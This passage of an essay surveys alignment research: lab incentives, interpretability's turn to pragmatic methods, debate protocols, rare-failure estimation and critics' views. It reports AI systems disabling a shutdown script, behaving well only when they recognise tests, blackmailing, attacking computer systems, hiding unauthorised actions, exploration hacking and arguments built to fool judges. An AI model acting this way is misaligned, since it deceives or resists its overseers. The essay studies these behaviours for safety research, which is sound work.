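Silence is also hard to interpret, because people who left quietly may have had no complaints or may have signed agreements not to voice them. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. After reporters revealed this, Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company was changing it. Carlsmith notes that Anthropic also used to have secret agreements of this kind and has since dropped them.

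People who join a lab are also a biased sample, in the lab's favour. Carlsmith is unusual even among them, because he already had a public reputation and negotiated his freedom to write before he arrived. A new graduate whose first job in alignment is at a lab has less to bargain with, and may never have had a long-range research programme to give up.

You also can't tell much about how worried someone is from whether they stayed at a lab or left. Hubinger stayed and thinks the danger is grave, while Leike quit one lab in protest and went to work for another.

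All this matters less when a witness describes events rather than a mood. If managers at OpenAI refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips, other people's contentment doesn't change that. Kahn's six anonymous sources may share a grievance, but their claim is specific enough that OpenAI could disprove it by publishing what the team received.

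## Why did interpretability teams turn toward present-day uses?

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Anthropic's interpretability team explained a similar change a year later. Both teams presented the change as their own judgment about what would help most. These explanations are better evidence of how teams choose projects than resignations, which can show that researchers are unhappy but rarely show how those choices are made.

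The field is small enough for two teams to influence its direction. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worked on "pragmatic" interpretability, DeepMind's name for its new approach.

### Taking a network apart

A neural network computes its answer with layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron turns the numbers it receives from earlier layers into a new number, called its activation. A developer can read every activation and still not know why the network gave a particular answer.

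Mechanistic interpretability began as an attempt to explain how models work. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper in which Elhage and colleagues compared the task to turning a finished program back into source code that people can read. They hoped it might even help people anticipate "the safety problems of powerful future models that have not yet been built". Part of the original aim was long-range, although the experiments used existing models.

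In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah of Anthropic says researchers hope to find features and circuits. A feature is something the network detects, such as a curve, a car or a floppy ear. A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. For example, a circuit for recognising dogs might combine a floppy-ear detector with a snout detector.

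Interpreting a neural network would be fairly easy if each neuron detected one thing, but one famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, as Nick Cammarata (2026) recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons, so the patterns overlap. When Olah (2023) wrote *Interpretability Dreams*, Anthropic's researchers were concentrating on superposition because they wanted a foundation for the rest of the field.

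### A sparse autoencoder in miniature

The main tool for separating the patterns is a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that researchers train on the activations of the first.

Imagine a network with only two neurons that has to represent three things. A car sets the neurons to (1, 0), a dog to (0, 1) and a cat to (1, 1). The first neuron responds to both cars and cats, so its value alone doesn't show which is in the picture. Even the two values together are ambiguous, since (3, 3) could mean a strong cat signal or strong signals for both car and dog.

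The autoencoder has a part for each pattern, and it tries to rebuild the activations from as few parts as possible. A simple way to score its attempts, where lower is better, is:

squared error + 0.1 × number of parts used

It can rebuild (3, 3) perfectly as a cat, which scores 0.1, or as a car and a dog, which scores 0.2. It uses the cat because that score is lower. This makes sense if only a few of the many things a network represents are relevant at any moment.

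Suppose the activations are (3, 3.1), because there is a cat and a faint trace of dog. An exact reconstruction needs two parts and scores 0.2. Using only a slightly stronger cat gives (3.05, 3.05), with a squared error of 0.005 and a score of 0.105. The lower score is better, so the autoencoder leaves out the dog. This is harmless unless the network later uses the faint signal.

Real autoencoders have far more parts and learn the patterns on their own. Researchers then work out what each part means by looking at what activates it. Errors in the rebuilt activations can hurt the model's performance. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that substituting them for the real activations at a single layer usually left a language model no better at predicting text than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao of OpenAI and Neel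 Nanda of Google DeepMind basically agreed, though Nanda thought the conversion into computing power was hard to do well and that autoencoders could still be useful.

### Why DeepMind's team changed its mind

Nanda and seven colleagues described their change of direction in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping to find a readable description of any activation. They judged their progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a limited number of parts. Newer designs did better, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before people could rely on the description.

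The researchers learned more when they tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. They had predicted that a detector built from a few interpretable parts would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary detector, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. They did better when researchers didn't know in advance what they were looking for. For example, autoencoders helped show that models have internal signals for whether they can recall facts about a particular person or place.

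Google DeepMind concluded that autoencoders were useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* still called them "a valuable tool" and described a new variant. The negative results are stronger evidence against relying on autoencoders for full understanding than against using them at all.

DeepMind's researchers saw other obstacles to full understanding. When they disable one component of a network, others sometimes make up for the loss, so the experiment doesn't show what the component was doing. Models had also begun to reason at length, use software tools and act over many turns, and most existing methods worked poorly on such complicated behaviour. The newer models were also more interesting to study, because they showed hints of scheming and other worrying behaviour that earlier models had not.

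The team argued that one more interpretability researcher would probably do more good by working on practical safety problems in modern models than by pursuing full understanding. They didn't claim that full understanding was impossible or that everyone should stop pursuing it.

### The rule about proxy tasks

Google DeepMind now wants researchers to test their work on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a goal concerning future ones. For example, researchers who want to find hidden goals in powerful AI systems can train a model to have a secret goal and ask colleagues who haven't been told the goal to discover it. A proxy task is good if success on it would make researchers believe they were closer to the real goal.

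A proxy task can also mislead. DeepMind's researchers give the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a badly designed test and still miss every model that lies without writing this. The researchers recommend regularly asking how a task might differ from the goal behind it.

The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, they started by reading its chain of thought rather than analysing its activations. The chain of thought suggested that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. Once they told it clearly that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

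The team still allows research driven by curiosity, but limits the time spent on it. It aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising, and expects exploratory work to eventually produce a result on some objective task. If the work can't do that, the team recommends moving on.

They want their research to pay off within about ten years, partly because they think AGI could well arrive in two to five years. But they say they would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away. They are sceptical of long-term bets without such feedback, and write that "Basic science without clear milestones feels like fumbling in the dark".

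Ten years is much longer than any product cycle, so the time limit alone is poor evidence that DeepMind cares only about its next model. I think the treatment of problems with no good proxy task is more worrying.

For dangers that current models can't yet show, the team usually advises waiting until models are capable enough to study. That is sensible advice for one researcher choosing a project, but if everyone follows it, nobody works on a danger until some model can show a version of it, which may leave little time to address it.

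### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the missing 8%

DeepMind's main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda presented this example first among the cases that had influenced him.

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the rate fell because the model had become much better at recognising tests, an ability called evaluation awareness, and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

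Lindsey's team found a pattern in the model's activations that accompanied evaluation awareness, and partly suppressed that pattern during the tests. The misaligned behaviour came back at a rate of about 8%.

The 8% figure is not a reliable estimate of the model's true rate. It could be too low, because the suppression was only partial, or too high, because interfering with a model's activations may cause bad behaviour directly. DeepMind's researchers call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. The result also depended on the method, since several ways of changing the activations stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't make it blackmail anyone. But the experiment showed that Anthropic couldn't rely on the 0% figure, which is important to know before a release.

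The best method was simple and needed only a pair of contrasting prompts to find the pattern. Sparse autoencoders did not beat it, despite all the work that had gone into them. The team got a useful answer even though they had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

The example fits DeepMind's rule less well than it first seems, because Lindsey's team didn't start with a proxy task. Someone wondered what would happen if they pushed the model towards thinking it was in real use, and when they tried it, the model blackmailed more. Lindsey told DeepMind's researchers that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful along the way. They replied, in effect, that exploring can work for his team because it has unusually good judgment and is among the first to study the internals of each new Claude model.

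The work supported a model release, but it also addressed a long-term problem, since a much more capable model could be better at behaving well only when people are testing it. That problem remains. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a real choice, in 43% of audit transcripts. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32%. Anthropic found this by examining model internals, but cheema complains that it gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour. For Sonnet 4.5, the change from 0% to 8% was at least a rough estimate.

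### What changed at Anthropic

Anthropic's team also moved away from complete understanding as its main goal. Its new horizon is 6 to 18 months, compared with DeepMind's ten years. Lindsey gives several reasons.

One reason is that monitors can rely less and less on what models write, a problem Pachocki described at OpenAI. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, monitors will have to look at activations.

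DeepMind drew almost the opposite lesson from the shutdown experiment, where reading the chain of thought was enough. Its team turned to practical problems partly because simple methods worked so well, while Anthropic's did so partly because it expects one of the simplest methods to get worse. Both can be right, since they were writing a year apart about different models.

Another reason is that teams now have real incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey writes that investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which details of the situation led to its decision. The team has put a lot of work into these investigations and into explaining the results to the public.

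Lindsey's team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour in new situations. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. This problem matters for the next Claude model and any more capable successor.

Some of the newer methods are also ambitious. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in plain language and another to rebuild the activation from that description. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must contain much of its information. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found cases in which Claude's activations represented the situation as a test but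 its output didn't mention this. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

The team also still does basic science, but its questions have changed. It still studies how models think and generalise, but at several levels of abstraction instead of mainly through small components. In July 2026 it published a book-length paper on the "J-space", its name for a subset of the patterns in Claude's inner computations. *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) explains that Anthropic compared these patterns to one prominent theory of conscious thought, and that many readers mistook the comparison for a claim that Claude is conscious.

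The paper introduced a tool, the J-lens, for reading which concepts a model is using partway through its computation. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas might represent "Texas" on the way to answering "Austin". In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that finds such intermediate steps more reliably. No product launch obviously needed a theory of the J-space, but a monitoring team would want a tool for reading concepts that a model uses but doesn't write.

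### The case for full understanding

In December 2025, Leo Gao defended the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion.

Gao compares practical methods to debugging a program by making it print messages as it runs. Each message tells you only a little, so you can easily build a false picture from them. A proper debugger lets you look inside the program, and you often discover that several of your assumptions were wrong. He thinks fully understanding a network would help in the same way when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they might if a model is scheming.

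He also argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers need knowledge that will still apply to it. If they know why an alignment method works, they have a better chance of predicting when it will fail. He writes that many practical methods will definitely fail at some point, and that people are just hoping they last long enough.

Gao argues that DeepMind's complaint about research without feedback doesn't apply here, because researchers can measure how well they understand a network. They can replace activations with predictions made from a human-readable explanation, or remove everything outside a proposed circuit, and see whether the model still works. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone has thought of, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. Gao thinks this leaves plenty of room for measurable progress,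 though a sceptic could fairly take it as a sign of how far away the goal is.

Gao's team has made progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but only in new models that it trains to have very few connections. The method can't scale to frontier models by itself. Gao hopes that it could produce a fully understood version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model of 2018, and that this would teach researchers how to understand GPT-2.

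One commenter on Gao's post questioned whether the goal makes sense, since a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering even a single question about the model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that changes the answer. If the goal is only to get more reliable answers than other methods give, the commenter didn't see why it should count as ambitious. The commenter still wanted this work to continue because it was more likely to apply to very different AI systems.

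Another respondent made probably the best argument for still seeking a deeper understanding of models. Practical methods often find a warning signal inside a model, which developers then try to remove. That can teach the model to hide the signal and keep the bad behaviour. A deeper understanding might let developers fix the cause, and might be harder for a model to fool. The respondent also liked practical interpretability but didn't want the field to abandon the deeper work, and thought an idea could be promising even if it needed ten years of work and a lot of help from AI.

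The newest argument for ambitious work is that researchers may have misunderstood the original problem. Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the circuit that first made superposition look convincing. He now thinks he and Olah misread it. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function (counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately) and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, researchers on a project he started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons they studied, even by their most generous measure.

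If Cammarata is right, sparse autoencoders were an attempt to untangle something that wasn't very tangled, and their failure is weak evidence about whether people can understand networks. But his essay is informal, and he admits that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Knowing what each neuron responds to also isn't nearly enough to know how billions of connections produce a decision. The labs' own models have secret designs, and testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether the methods work on them, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

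The labs are still interested in such ideas. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire also does practical research. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes detectors that use a model's activations to spot when the model is cheating on a task.

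### Science, deployment and private reasons

Some of the teams' reasons would also apply to a university group with no product. The poor results with autoencoders are the clearest example, since anyone with the same models could have found them. Another is that models became able to recognise when they were being tested, which gave researchers something new to study.

But the autoencoder results only partly explain the turn toward present-day uses. Gao agreed that the errors were large and responded by training models that are easier to understand. Cammarata went back to looking at neurons. DeepMind's team looked at much the same evidence and stopped making full understanding its main goal. The results gave all of them good reason to doubt autoencoders, but what they did next also depended on how soon they expected AGI and how much they trusted research without quick feedback.

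Anthropic's investigations come much more directly from deployment. A company whose model has attacked someone's computer has to find out why, and can't wait for a complete theory of neural networks. The worry about reasoning that models don't write down rests on a scientific finding about what models can do, and a theorist might care about it just as much as a company, but it is urgent because companies already rely on reading what their models write.

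Access also matters, because researchers inside a lab can study the newest model before anyone else, along with training records that outsiders never see. Google DeepMind advises people to work where they have an advantage over others. For lab staff, that will often mean studying the company's latest model, even without a manager telling them to.

The teams' explanations can't show what would have happened without these pressures. People who have changed direction tend to describe the reasons that still seem good to them. DeepMind's researchers, for example, now consider the strongest argument for the change to be that the new approach seems to work, which they could only have learned after trying it. They were also using the announcement to recruit people. Useful evidence would include how many staff worked on each kind of project before and after the change, which proposals the teams turned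 down, and whether the people preparing a release asked for help that the teams felt unable to refuse.

If sparse autoencoders had produced better results, DeepMind's team might well have continued with its earlier research approach for longer, but Anthropic would still have had incidents to investigate.

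## Which problems do critics say are being left out?

DeepMind's interpretability team advises waiting to study some dangers until models are capable enough to show them. But Geoffrey Irving thinks some dangers may appear only once AI passes human level, when people might not get a second chance. He and other researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) founded Resolution together with Timaeus, a group that applies pure mathematics to neural networks.

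### Why Resolution stayed outside the labs

Resolution's founders see "too few total bets" at the labs. Their own list of bets includes debate and other ways of supervising very capable AI, the mathematics of learning, game theory, agent foundations, and the study of the personalities that models pick up in training. Resolution doesn't consider any of these highly likely to succeed alone, but it hopes that one or two will, or that partial successes will fill each other's gaps.

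Irving told the podcast 80,000 Hours that alignment researchers need a way to study superintelligence before it exists. The labs mostly do this by experimenting on the most capable models they have. Researchers can also design small experiments around an obstacle they expect later, or model a superintelligent system mathematically and see which training methods would work on it. Irving thinks the labs cover these other two approaches badly.

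Joining a lab would have given the founders access to the best models and a view of how companies train them. But they doubted that they could avoid being drawn into urgent work, even if a lab promised them freedom. Some of their research may also produce only evidence that alignment is hard, and they think it is easier to speak out forcefully about that from outside a lab.

To resist the pull of urgent work in their own organisation, they plan to give the directors of each research area a lot of control over what their teams study, and to support other independent groups. Irving also argues against dropping everything but the leading idea once superintelligence looks close. He says extra money and computing power usually do less and less for an idea that already has plenty, so some of it is better spent elsewhere. He also expects people to be arguing about how close superintelligence is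 until perhaps a week before someone trains it.

Resolution could also make the field's problems worse. It wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and a $160 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving lets it pay well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer. Experienced alignment researchers are scarce. Resolution's founders concede that they may be taking them from other new organisations, and they don't plan to train many beginners.

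Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark welcomed the competition. He wrote in *Import AI 461* that groups like this improve the odds of having good enough alignment methods before AI systems start building their successors, and that they can raise the alarm if the labs do something dangerous. Other groups are trying similar approaches. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, wants to define safety properties precisely and then invent mechanisms that provably have them, as cryptographers did for secret communication.

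### What a guarantee about debate would promise

Of the neglected programmes, debate has the most developed theory. Resolution hopes to prove that errors become rare given enough training and good human judgments, which is called an asymptotic guarantee. UK AISI chose this kind of proof when Irving worked there, as a compromise between experiments on current models, which might be too weak as evidence about future ones, and a complete proof that a system is safe, which might be too hard to get.

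A guarantee like this still allows some errors. If a system answers 10,000 questions a day and is wrong at most 0.1% of the time, it can give ten wrong answers a day. Developers might be able to tolerate ten random mistakes, but the mistakes would be a much bigger problem if a very capable system could choose which ten questions to get wrong.

For this reason, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* considers a setting in which a few errors can't do much harm. An AI system does research for an AI company in a data centre with no outside connection. After perhaps 12 hours, it sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. They also keep training the system while they use it, so that it doesn't gradually become less honest.

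Even there, the argument needs several assumptions. The human judges have to be right often enough on the questions that reach them. An honest debater has to be able to win with a realistic amount of computing power. And the AI systems have to try the strategies that would earn them the most reward. A system that wanted to keep a bad habit could avoid trying the alternative, so that training never reinforced it. This is called exploration hacking, and nobody knows how to rule it out. According to the sketch, ruling it out will very likely take new ways of looking inside models. Even the theory of debate therefore partly depends on interpretability. The sketch also said in 2025 that a strong case for safety could not yet be made this way.

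### Arguments that nobody can refute

The assumption about computing power has caused the most trouble. In the example about counting primes, Bob could find Alice's error only because he knew the right counts.

At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She changed the rules to stop several ways a dishonest debater could win, but found one she couldn't stop. The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate. The honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one could reply that an opponent would point to the mistake if there were one.

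Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. Irving thinks that once AI systems are working on things people can't check, the problem could affect any method that uses AI to help people supervise AI, including the methods labs use now.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed who has to find the mistake. Alice still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now only estimates how likely each of them is to be true. Alice then has to pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. If her argument contains a mistake that neither of them can find, Bob can give all the smaller claims low probabilities, and Alice loses because she can't show that any particular estimate is unreasonable.

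This also lets Bob defeat an honest debater's correct argument by being slightly too doubtful about many of its parts, if the conclusion depends on all of them. The guarantee therefore covers only questions for which Alice can find a stable argument, meaning one that survives small errors in the probabilities. When she can't, the method rejects her claim even if it is true, which is safe but not very useful.

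*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), the newest result, introduces a simpler protocol. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too delicate, in which case she loses, or choose one of her smaller claims to debate further.

Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is sound because most of the 99 published papers on it correctly support it, and that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching a false claim.

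If Alice had said that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, one false claim would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. The new rules let him win by pointing out that her majority could be overturned by a single false claim.

Debates have several layers, because Alice can defend her claim about a single paper by breaking it down again. If Bob has a one in four chance of succeeding at each of three layers, he catches her in one run out of 64, so about 300 runs would catch her 99% of the time. If every claim had 99 parts, there would be nearly a million claims at the bottom (99 × 99 × 99), and checking them all would take far longer.

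Each side now does best by being honest on every question, whatever the other side does. In the 2025 version, Bob's winning strategy could depend in a complicated way on what Alice did, and the guarantee held only on average across questions. Li and colleagues expect the change to make training easier.

They also proved that any method that relies only on asking people for judgments, and assumes nothing about how people reach them, needs about as many questions as theirs. A method that needs far fewer would have to assume something about how human judgment works.

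The restriction to stable arguments could be a serious limitation, because a lot of good reasoning depends on every step being right. If a conclusion depends on 100 steps, a dishonest debater has to get only one wrong, and an opponent who picks a step at random has a 1% chance of finding it. UK AISI expected most real problems to contain at least one step like this. Li and colleagues, however, think people should be suspicious of any argument that combines many fuzzy judgments and fails if one of them is slightly off.

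Irving says the labs do hardly any theory, but debate is a partial exception. Two of the researchers on the 2025 paper and one of the four on the 2026 paper work at Google DeepMind. The company also has a practical reason to be interested in debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of one AI system writing a large change to a program while another looks for bugs, so that a person has to settle only one narrow question, such as which version of a library is in use. Li and colleagues mention that developers have already used something like debate to train models on mathematics, with one model criticising a proof and another criticising the criticism.

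Labs can't yet use the full debate method. According to Irving, current models manage a couple of rounds of argument before their accuracy drops sharply, whereas people can keep going for hours. A product team has little reason to work on debates with dozens of rounds.

### Failures too rare to test for

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working on failures so rare that testers would probably never see one. It uses heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs, to estimate how a network will behave from its internal workings. Researchers start by assuming that quantities in the network are unrelated, and revise the estimate whenever they find a connection.

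A hypothetical assistant deletes a company's backups whenever three of its internal signals are active at once. Each signal is active for one request in 1,000, so if the signals are independent, all three coincide once in a billion requests. A developer who tests a million random requests has about a 99.9% chance of seeing no failures. But if customers send ten billion requests, the assistant will delete the backups about ten times.

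Suppose someone examines the network and finds that two of the signals partly respond to the same word, so that when the first is active, the second is active half the time. The estimate rises 500-fold to 1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/1,000, or one in two million, which means about 5,000 failures in ten billion requests. The million tests would still have missed the problem about 61% of the time.

The developer in this example already knows which signals matter, but nobody knows this for a real network, and ARC wants to find the connections automatically from the network's weights. The same approach might help with a system that behaves well until it sees convincing evidence that it could get away with misbehaving, since testers may never produce that evidence.

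Early experiments had mixed results. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tried to predict how often small language models would produce particular very unlikely words. Two kinds of method beat ordinary sampling. The one closer to ARC's theory, which extrapolates from the network's internal activations, did worse than importance sampling, which looks for inputs likely to cause the rare output and then corrects for having favored them.

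By late 2025 ARC had a clearer target, which was for estimates worked out from a network's weights to be at least as accurate as estimates from sampling with the same computing power. The whole programme is based on a conjecture, roughly that if a network has a property that would be an outrageous coincidence in a random one, there is a short explanation for it that a computer can check. In 2025 UK AISI listed a precise version among the problems it wanted settled, and Resolution hopes that complexity theorists who have never worked on alignment might help.

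Labs would welcome this tool because they handle so many requests that even very rare failures happen. But they can already get some of the benefit from importance sampling and from people who attack their models to find weaknesses. ARC's approach would have to work on frontier models before a release team had much use for it.

### What training selects

One question is which solution a network learns when two fit the training data equally well. In ARC's problem about the diamond in the vault, for example, a reporter that gives honest answers and one that gives the answers people would believe do equally well in training.

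Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives an answer for an idealised learner. This learner considers every possible setting of the network's weights and updates on the data by the rules of probability. For each solution, it prefers a low value of roughly

n × L + λ × ln n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average error, ln is the natural logarithm, and λ is called the learning coefficient. λ is low if many nearby settings of the weights work almost equally well, and high if the settings have to be just right. So λ measures complexity, and a solution with a low λ takes up more of the space that training searches.

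Suppose the honest reporter is more complicated than the dishonest one and its λ is higher by 20. If both always give the right answer in training, training favors the dishonest one, and more data of the same kind only strengthens that bias.

Now suppose the developers add cases in which the two reporters differ and people know the truth, so that the dishonest reporter's average error is 0.01 higher. With 10,000 examples, its disadvantage from errors is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, and its advantage from simplicity is 20 × ln 10,000, or about 184, so the learner still selects it. With 100,000 examples, the disadvantage is 1,000 and the advantage is only about 230, so the learner selects the honest reporter. The switch happens at around 20,000 examples.

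Nobody can do this calculation for a real reporter. Training also starts from one setting of a network's weights and improves it step by step, rather than considering every setting, and it is an open question how far the theory applies to this process. Timaeus has tried to answer it with experiments, and Resolution reports that the work now has practical applications in networks with billions of parameters.

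One recent tool measures how a model's behaviour would respond to small changes in its training data. UK AISI hoped to do the reverse and work out what change in the data would produce a given change in behaviour. That could help to find situations in which a model would act badly, or show that it had been avoiding strategies during training. Resolution's founders say the theory might identify which things to adjust, such as the best moment in training to intervene, but can't show how to adjust them.

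The labs have plenty of reason to want to understand how training generalises, which worries both Pachocki at OpenAI and Lindsey at Anthropic. But a lab can also train the model, see what happens and adjust the data, which is quicker than developing a theory as long as people can recognise the bad behaviour.

### Concepts, agents and groups of agents

Work on agent foundations continued after MIRI cut back its research. Irving describes current work as modelling what AI systems become in the limit, and how a system can reason about itself without the reasoning becoming circular. He thinks some of the ideas could help with more practical methods like debate.

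John Wentworth, an independent researcher, studies when two minds must share a concept, a general version of MIRI's question about finding "diamond" in an AI system's model of the world. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell proved a result about two systems that make the same predictions but may use different concepts.

Given two batches of 1,000 flips of a biased coin, you can work out the bias quite accurately from either batch alone. Once you know the bias, the first batch doesn't help you predict the second. Wentworth and Lorell call a quantity with both properties a natural latent. They proved that if another system's concepts fully account for the connection between the two batches, the bias can be calculated from those concepts, however strange they are. They also showed that without further assumptions, no broader conditions guarantee that a concept can be translated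 in this way.

If "diamond" or "honest" were like the bias of the coin, people could hope to find those concepts in a superintelligence. The theorem doesn't identify which human concepts qualify or show how to locate them in a network. A lab with a model to release has no use for the theorem yet. But DeepMind's 2025 proof that capable agents must learn a model of their surroundings shows that a large company can sometimes do this kind of work anyway.

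Multi-agent safety concerns what can go wrong when AI systems interact. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues at the Cooperative AI Foundation and elsewhere divided these failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Each system may pass its own tests and still contribute to such a failure. Two companies' pricing agents could learn to keep prices high, even though neither company asked for that.

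*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, a September 2026 paper, describes a related problem. Debaters can be honest, follow all the rules and still use the transcript to disclose information they shouldn't. For example, a debater reviewing a company's software could win with true statements chosen to reveal confidential details. The proofs about debate show that the judge reaches the right answer, but they don't cover what else the debaters achieve along the way.

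UK AISI funds game theory research on questions such as how people could use an AI system that may be trying to manipulate them. Labs now have a good reason to study teams of their own agents, because they sell them. Anthropic found in 2026 that such teams could behave worse than single agents. Labs have less reason to study how their agents interact with a competitor's, since no company is responsible for the whole system or can test it alone.

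### Easy problems and unfamiliar AI

In *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What to Do About It* (2024), Wentworth also explained why he thinks so few people do this kind of work. He wrote that most safety researchers work on easy problems instead of those that humanity's survival might depend on, and compared the field to a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In his account, newcomers often start with the central problems, find that they can't make progress, and talk themselves into something more manageable. He proposed recruiting people with much stronger technical skills, roughly those of a working researcher with a physics PhD.

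This charge applies to nonprofits and universities as much as to companies. It is also hard to test, because people disagree about which problems are central, and MIRI's history shows that very able people can work for years on a problem they consider central without making progress. DeepMind's interpretability team would say that researchers can only tell whether they are getting closer to a solution by working on problems where they can measure progress. Wentworth would presumably reply that this doesn't help if those problems aren't the ones that need solving.

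In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth applied the same criticism to research on containing AI systems that might be plotting against their developers. He thought it more likely that disaster would come from an early AI system that did alignment research with no bad intentions and produced a solution that looked right but wasn't. People would then rely on that solution to build a superintelligence.

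Steven Byrnes, who studies neuroscience and AI safety at the Astera Institute, worries that researchers are neglecting a different problem, how to align AI that isn't a language model. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argued that superintelligence will come from some other kind of AI, probably one that learns more like a human brain. He thought a small team might build it and that it could become superhuman very quickly.

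Byrnes thinks language models are fairly well behaved largely because they pick up human habits, along with knowledge, from human writing. A brain-like system would learn mainly by trial and error, and its goals would depend on what its designers rewarded. Most rewards that anyone knows how to write down would make it ruthless. People also learn from rewards, yet most care about others, so Byrnes tries to work out which innate drives in the brain produce compassion and whether an AI system could have something similar.

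The labs' plans mostly leave this out, and DeepMind's plan does so explicitly. Companies also have no such system to test. Language models have improved a great deal since Byrnes wrote, which counts against his forecast. But even if he was wrong about language models, he could still be right about rewards, since developers now use much more reinforcement learning to train these models. And if AI systems take over AI research, they may invent the next method.

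### The opposite criticism

Jessica Dai, then a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, made nearly the opposite complaint in *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023). She agreed that commercial incentives shape alignment research, but thought talk of distant catastrophe helped hide their influence.

Dai examined the work OpenAI and Anthropic called alignment, which at that time was mainly training models on human preferences and written principles. She argued that this training makes a model more pleasant and easier to control, and therefore easier to sell. She doubted that it would prevent a catastrophe, if one takes that danger seriously, and said it did little for people whom AI was already harming. In her view, calling this work alignment let companies present product development as a service to humanity.

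Dai and Resolution's founders both say that methods for making a chatbot behave are a poor answer to the question of superintelligence, but they disagree about what is missing. More theorems about debate would not help someone whom an automated system has wrongly refused a loan. A better appeals process might, but it would do nothing to align a superintelligence. A lab could neglect both problems, and the paper counts by Strauss and colleagues suggest that harms in everyday use do get little attention.

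Her description fits the labs of 2023 better than those of 2026, since experiments with deliberately deceptive models are hard to explain as product features. But when Delaney and colleagues counted the labs' safety papers a year after her description, training on human feedback was still the largest category, and people still disagree about how much of that research counts as alignment work.

### Can AI do the neglected work?

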